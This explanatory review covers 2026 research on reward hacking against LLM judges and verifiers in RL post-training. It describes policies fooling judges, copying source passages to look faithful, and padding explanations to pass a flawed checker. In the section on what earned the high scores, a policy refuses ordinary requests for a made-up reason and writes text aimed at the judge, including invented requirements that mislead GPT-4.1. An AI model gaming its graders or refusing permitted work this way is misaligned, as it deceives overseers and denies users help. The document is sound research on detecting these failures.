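The policies' accuracy might have stayed flat even with a perfect judge, so Wang repeated the training with a program that compared each answer with the correct one. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' errors probably held it back.

With true labels, the smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059, so Wang could not detect any learning. Its failure to improve with the judges is therefore weak evidence against them. The drops in its score are stronger evidence, because it ended at 0.32 with true labels but at 0.09 with the weakest Qwen judge and 0.02 with a 1B OLMo judge.

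The policies appeared to improve during training. With the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on its training responses rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Policies sample tokens at random in training, whereas the test results above use the most probable token at each step. Wang tested the policy both ways after 50 steps and found an accuracy gain of 0.23 with random sampling but only 0.035 with the most probable tokens, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already preferred. The same happened early in training with true labels, so it is not a sign of reward hacking.

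### The judge or the gap?

Before training most of the policies, Wang chose two comparisons to test the explanations against each other. In the first, the 3B Qwen judge was 6.3 times as large as its 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times as large as its 1.5B policy. The gap in measured skill was also wider between the 3B judge and its policy. If the gap determined how quickly a policy learned to fool its judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the 7B judge. Instead, the 3B judge's policy reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner and went on to fool its judge more deeply. The second comparison was also evidence against the gap explanation.

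Across the 12 pairings, policies tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and late h was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and late h was −0.30, and its interval included zero. But Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, so the gap and AUC overlap heavily, and 12 pairings were too few to separate them. Neither measure was clearly correlated with how quickly policies fooled the judges.

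Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict how easily judges from different families were fooled. Among judges with 7B to 8B parameters, late h ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

Wang also paired the 1.5B policy with a smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B. The policy reached h = 0.3 after about 18 steps, compared with 17 for the 1.5B Qwen judge, so the smaller judge did not fail sooner. But the smaller judge solved 58.5 percent of the test problems itself, almost as many as the policy, and h ended close to 1 with both judges, which left little room for a difference. The study did not test a policy clearly more capable than its judge, where a gap should matter most.

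Another test was inconclusive. Wang selected a statistic computed from the judges' scores that had predicted late h well in eight pairings, then used it to predict the results for three new judges. The statistic ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ranked all three correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

None of these judges had been trained for the task, and each answered in one word. Wang did not test judges that solve the problem themselves before reading the policy's solution. Such judges might catch more wrong sums.

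### Copying the source

Judges without a reference answer also grade retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which find passages relevant to a question and use a language model to answer from them. A common criterion is faithfulness, the extent to which the passages support the answer. A sentence copied from a passage is always faithful, even if it doesn't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained policies on easily computed measures of word overlap as proxies for the criteria used by judges without a reference. Because the judges did not supply the reward, the policies did not learn from any judge's particular errors. They learned to copy, which the judges would also rate as highly faithful.

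On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the original models answered 51 percent correctly and the trained policies averaged 21 percent. An answer counts only if the policy states it itself, so a copied passage that never answers the question is not counted as correct. Across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (correlation −0.74). Copying also appeared in three model families. It occurred even with papers published after the models' training data ended, so the policies were not reciting memorized text.

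A penalty for bad formatting, a common defense against reward hacking, made copying worse. In a controlled comparison with six random seeds, the copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when Nagori used only a cleaning step. The penalty was capped, and if every response in a group reaches the cap, GRPO cancels the penalty and training favors responses based on their overlap with the source. That could explain why the penalty didn't stop copying, but not why copying increased.

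Average scores from a judge can also hide the problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used automatic measure, returned no score for 28 to 41 percent of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 percent of the original models' answers to the same questions. Its average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that other defenses only replaced one shortcut with another. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty on copying led the model to decline most questions. The paper's own reward credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds information beyond what was in the question.

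### An exact score for every response

In most tasks, researchers can only estimate how far a judge's score differs from true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can calculate the difference for every response. A 4B policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the tool involved or the user's role. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

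The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) with recall (the share of needed features that the policy cites). Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy against several flawed checkers while the exact program scored the same responses. One checker measured only sufficiency, or how far the cited features settle the decision. The next table uses a decision that depends on three features to show why this encourages the policy to cite unneeded ones.

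| Features cited | Relevant ones | Sufficiency | Precision | Recall | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | below 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A policy that cannot reliably identify which features matter can get full marks from this checker by citing almost all of them. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one training run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. Both averages moved outside the range of every other run within the first third of training, while explanation length stayed normal. Monitoring only length, as MiniMax did, would have missed the change.

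After 150 steps, the first run scored 0.940 for sufficiency on 96 test cases, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained with the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. In a repeat of the experiment with different software, models and settings, training for sufficiency again did worse than training with the exact score in all ten runs. But the shortfall was much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

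Even a sound measure of quality can miss padding on some tasks. The padding policy had the highest combined score of any version, 0.779, on real access rules not used in its training, although its precision tied for the lowest. It cited nearly every feature, which lowers the combined score only slightly when many features are relevant.

One of the flawed checkers used a language model, Claude Haiku, and did no measurable harm. The policy trained against it reached a true score of 0.865, about the same as with exact scoring. But Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the checking. Haiku's task was much easier than that of Wang's judges, who had to decide whether an answer was right.

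Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations. For sufficiency, the rate before training was 21 percent. Haiku's rate was 9 percent, but they tested it only after these training runs and on a separate set of cases. Haiku's scores were too high on average at the start of training, so the team had expected reward hacking. The harmless outcome fits Haiku's low error rate in ranking explanations better than it fits the high scores, as one would expect with a method that uses only relative rewards.

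### What a training log leaves out

Developers usually have no exact program to compare with. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training log cannot take its place. Let p be the share of responses that a verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, then

accuracy = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, but accuracy falls if q rises fast enough. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while q goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward rises by 0.4 and accuracy drops from 0.40 to 0.36.

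The training log contains the prompts, responses, rewards and updates. It would be the same no matter which accepted responses were wrong, so no monitor can detect the errors from the log alone. A person who notices that 5 + 8 + 28 is not 31 adds the missing information about correctness. Moya and colleagues propose audits that reveal the true labels of some accepted responses, and use those labels to correct the policy's updates. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy fell as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline.

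Rewards can also carry almost no information. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a medical RAG system with several methods of checking whether evidence supports a claim. One method, based on a language model's probabilities, labeled more than 97 percent of claims neutral, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### What a reference answer changes

If Wang's judge had been given the reference answer, 41, it could have rejected 31 without adding up the pictures. Nearly all the mistakes in Wang's sample end in a wrong number, so comparing them with the reference answer would catch them. That comparison would not stop a judge from accepting replies with no content, as many of the judges in the previous section did.

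A reference answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' checkers had access to the right decision and accepted any explanation that stated it. It distinguished good explanations from bad ones no better than chance. Almost every response received the full reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714.

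For Nagori's medical questions, a check against the reference answer would reject a response that copies a passage and never answers. But some policies stated their answer first and then added copied text. These policies remained accurate, so the check would accept their responses despite the copied text.

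## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labeled responses, because training a policy against every candidate would take far more compute. This works only if the more accurate judge also trains the better policy. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training policies against judges that reason in writing and judges that only give a verdict. The reasoning judges led to higher-rated policies in one study, but in the other they usually led to lower-rated policies despite being more accurate.

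### Reasoning judges on general chat

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. This model scored responses to many kinds of prompt on a scale from 0 to 9. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters to reproduce those scores, then used these smaller judges to supply the rewards for training three policies with 4B to 8B parameters. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

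The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is gpt-oss-120b's. A judge that gives 8 to a response that deserves 5 earns 0.89. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly. Before it, 5 to 10 percent of their judgments were malformed, and afterwards less than 1 percent were.

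The team trained the policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell steeply. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14B judge. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with one policy, and it did not prevent the fall either.

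The gold scores of models trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The judges' accuracy does not explain this difference. The table gives their agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
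| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

The judge that agreed most often with gpt-oss-120b used rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt, yet the policies trained with this judge still learned to exploit it. The distilled 4B judge and the undistilled 8B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often, but they had opposite effects on the policies they trained.

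Longer reasoning also helped. The distilled 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens before each score. When Liu and colleagues distilled versions that wrote about 200 and 43 tokens, agreement fell to 86.0 and 79.9, and the policies trained with them did worse on average. Reward hacking was most severe with the shortest reasoning.

The team repeated the comparison with pairwise 8B judges, rewarding each response by its win rate against the others in its group. The reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b's choice 94.8 percent of the time, and the non-reasoning judge did so 90.0 percent of the time. Again, only the policy trained against the reasoning judge did well under the gold evaluator. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise judges, so the team tried only one policy, Llama 3.1 8B.

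### What earned the high scores

Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests for a made-up reason. It also added text, aimed at the judge, that vouched for the refusal. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted the reason and gave high scores, although it had been instructed to treat such attempts as very poor responses. Further changes to the instructions did not help.

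The Llama policy had therefore also exploited its judge, but with responses that the gold evaluator overrated as well. Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the gold evaluator's reasoning. Distillation from that evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, may also have passed on its weaknesses. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b will probably overrate the same responses, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge will exploit the gold evaluator too.

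The weakness affected GPT-4.1 as well as gpt-oss-120b. The Llama policies also scored well on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compared their responses with those of a baseline model. The table gives scores in percent after the benchmark's adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
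| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini, high effort | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The hard prompts include software engineering and mathematics problems. An 8B model is very unlikely to have become better at these than o4-mini, or ten times as good as a 70B model from its own family. The policy trained with the pairwise judge again wrote text aimed at the judge, including made-up requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which counted against the other model's answer. The scores therefore show how well the policy influenced GPT-4.1 and are weak evidence of how helpful its answers were.

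### The opposite ranking in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev and colleagues used a 32B Qwen3 model that does not reason as the gold evaluator. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 other pairs. They then used it to label more pairs and trained judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters on them. The Answer-Only judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts, while the Thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

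The policies trained with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of responses for the judge to compare. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β(m⁺ − m⁻)), where m = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and m measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, usually 0.02 in this study, controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The judge only picks the preferred response, so narrow and clear preferences count equally.

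To compare the policies, the team used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The gold evaluator judged pairs of stories from different policies and stages of training, and the team fitted ratings R to the results so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of the time. Only differences between ratings from the same fit are meaningful.

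The Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the Answer-Only judges at every size. But when a 4B judge trained a 4B policy, the policy peaked at 961 Elo with the Answer-Only judge and at 803 with the Thinking judge. This 158-point gap means the gold evaluator would prefer stories from the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge about 71 percent of the time. With untrained judges, the Thinking judge produced the better policy, at 542 Elo compared with 476 for Answer-Only.

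The next table covers all eight settings the team compared, using a separate set of ratings. A positive number means the Answer-Only judge led to the higher peak.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of Answer-Only (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
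| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with Answer-Only judges beat those trained with Thinking judges in seven of the eight settings, and the interval for the gap excludes zero in five. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the story comparisons. Each policy was trained once, and another run might give a different gap. Policies with Answer-Only judges also declined less after their peak, losing an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for those with Thinking judges.

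### Judge checkpoints and judge size

A judge can also become less useful as it becomes more accurate during training. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B Thinking judge at several points in its training and trained a policy against each version. The judge was 79.2 percent accurate after 250 steps and 82.3 percent accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This comparison holds the judge's format and training method constant, although it too could reflect chance differences between runs.

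Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4B policy peaked at 1,488 Elo with a 4B Answer-Only judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. Size helped less consistently with thinking judges, where the 8B judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14B judge (1,507 against 1,451). Liu and colleagues likewise found that larger non-reasoning judges gave higher peaks before reward hacking began.

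The creative writing ratings come from an evaluator that compares stories two at a time, so they cannot capture how repetitive the whole collection is. At its peak, the policy trained against the 4B Answer-Only judge began 94 percent of its stories with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories the policies wrote at their peaks. It chose the Answer-Only story in 17 of 40 comparisons when the policies were trained with 4B judges, and in 25 of 40 when they were trained with 14B judges. Based on the gold evaluator's ratings, the expected counts were about 27 and 33. The team calls this check inconclusive, but it suggests that much of the Answer-Only advantage depends on which model grades the stories.

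### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways, and any of them could affect the result.

| | Chat experiments | Story experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | GRPO, mainly with scores from 0 to 9 | Online DPO with pairwise verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on verdicts |
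| Training of non-reasoning judges | Imitation of scores | Imitation of verdicts |
| Gold evaluator | Reasons before scoring | Gives only a verdict |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator produced no reasoning, so their Thinking judges were not trained on any. The closest match in the chat experiments is the pair of judges trained without distillation, which also led to reward hacking. Both studies therefore found problems with judges whose training rewarded only the final score or verdict.

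Raychev and colleagues' main comparison changes the training objective along with the format, so it cannot show that reasoning itself was harmful. The Answer-Only judges were trained to imitate verdicts, while the Thinking judges learned from rewards. Training an Answer-Only judge with the same rewards would help separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues' comparison has a similar limit, because their distilled judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, while the non-reasoning judges learned only from the scores.

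The task may matter too. Checking whether a chat response follows its instructions takes several steps, which a judge can work through in writing. A preference between two stories may be harder to break down into steps, and a written argument could draw the judge's attention to whatever is easiest to describe. Neither study tested this.

In both studies, the judges that did better worked in the same way as the gold evaluator. The reasoning judges distilled from the gold evaluator did better when it reasoned, and the Answer-Only judges usually did better when it answered directly. A policy will score well with a gold evaluator that shares the errors of the judge that trained it, so this similarity could explain some of the advantage in each case. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they started from when they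 judge unfamiliar stories, and that the gold evaluator and the Answer-Only judges share such preferences.

Both gold evaluators are learned models, and neither study had people systematically grade the policies' output. Having people and both kinds of gold evaluator grade the same policies would show how much each result depends on the choice of evaluator.

### Errors that a fixed test misses

A judge can pass a test on a fixed set of responses and still misjudge what the policy writes later, as with MiniMax's length bias. An error that affects few of the test pairs may affect many of the later responses.

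Suppose judge X makes random mistakes on 10 percent of story pairs. Judge Y's only mistake is to prefer any story that ends with a moral, and such endings always make a story worse. If a share q of the stories end this way, a random pair contains exactly one of them with probability 2q(1 − q), and judge Y is wrong on all those pairs.

| Stories ending with a moral | Accuracy of judge X | Accuracy of judge Y |
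|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 96% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 98% | 90% | 96% |

A developer who tests both judges on the original stories will choose Y. Training against Y then makes the moral endings more common, and Y's accuracy on the policy's stories drops to chance. That accuracy recovers once nearly every story has a moral, because few pairs then differ in this respect, but by then the policy has learned to add morals. Measures that account for what the policy writes, such as exposure, avoid part of this problem. In their experiments on exposure, Lyu and colleagues found that the judges' ordinary accuracy did worse than chance at predicting which patterns policies would exploit.

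Errors also differ in how much they change the policy. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing the verdict on a pair changes the gradient of the online DPO loss by

β∇(m⁺ − m⁻)

where y⁺ is now the response that the gold evaluator prefers. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair, whereas an accuracy score counts every wrong verdict equally. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results and did not measure it.

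According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), some errors do no harm. For a simplified policy, the paper proves that a wrong reward has almost no effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce the response. A wrong reward is also usually harmless if it is below the policy's average reward, because training does not favor such responses.

A judge's error can even help training. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was more likely to produce the mediocre response at first, so training concentrated on it and stalled. When the mediocre response was wrongly scored −1 as well, the policy moved straight to the best one.

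Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the ground truth for how much each one improved. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. It usually predicted improvement better, but still not well.

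Judges with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite effects on the model they train, even when both judges reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared RRM-32B, a specialized judge, with Qwen3-14B, an ordinary chat model. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on any of three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy improved steadily when trained against Qwen3-14B. When it was trained against RRM-32B, its reward also rose, but its average score on tests of chat, science, coding and instruction following collapsed. Programs can check the answers on several of those tests, so this result depends less on a learned gold evaluator than the results of the two main studies do.

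Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated with those results at above 0.92, which fits the earlier evidence for supervising rationales. However, they tested only a handful of judges, and on one benchmark the accuracies were all between about 73 and 76 percent. Such a narrow range makes a strong correlation with accuracy hard to find.

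The benefit of a more accurate judge can also be lost when a training program converts its verdicts into rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who developed the ranking rewards described earlier, trained a generative and a discriminative model from the same 3B base on the same preferences. The generative model was clearly better at choosing between responses, but most of its advantage disappeared in policy training, where the reward was the probability it gave to its verdict.

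### One set of criteria for the whole group

Hu, He and colleagues designed CE-RM-4B, the judge without tools described earlier, to close the gap between a judge's accuracy and its value in training. They attribute the gap partly to pairwise judging, which suits benchmarks made of pairs but doesn't give GRPO the separate reward it needs for each response. They also object to judges that write new criteria for every response, because two responses to the same prompt may then be judged by different standards. CE-RM-4B therefore applies one set of criteria to every response and scores each one separately from 0 to 10.

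Before training, the team tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-Max to judge responses with separate criteria and with shared criteria. Shared criteria raised its accuracy from 90.3 to 90.6 percent on RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, and from 81.5 to 83.0 percent on RM-Bench, which has six.

Scores for single responses are expensive to collect from people, so the team derived its training rewards from about 5,700 labeled pairs. For each prompt, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score the preferred response twice and the rejected response twice. Each set's reward is the share of the four possible comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. If the preferred response gets 8 and 7 and the rejected one gets 7 and 5, the preferred response scores higher in three comparisons, so the criteria earn 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward.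 The evaluation that gave the preferred response 8 earns 1 because 8 is higher than both of the rejected response's scores, and the one that gave it 7 earns 0.5 because 7 is higher than only one of them.

Hu, He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps against three pointwise judges. The table gives results for groups of eight responses.

| Judge used in training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
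|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Judge with separate criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

CE-RM-4B led to the best policy on all three tests, and the comparison with the third row suggests that shared criteria contributed. Averaging four evaluations per response helped further, raising the creative writing score from 42.9 to 48.0 with groups of four.

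Here the more accurate judge trained the better policy, but the policy's lead was much smaller than the judge's. CE-RM-4B averaged 20.9 points higher than CompassJudger1-32B on five judging benchmarks, while the policy it trained scored only 2.9 points higher on the original Arena-Hard. The experiment does not test whether pairwise judging causes the gap, because all three judges were pointwise. When Liu and colleagues switched to pairwise judges in their experiments, the pattern did not change.

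Language models also grade Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues' policy earned high scores on its second version by misleading GPT-4.1. Their policies usually trained for 700 steps or more before their gold scores began to climb quickly, nearly three times as long as CE-RM-4B's policy trained. Training CE-RM-4B's policy for longer, with people or programs grading its responses, would show whether its gains last.
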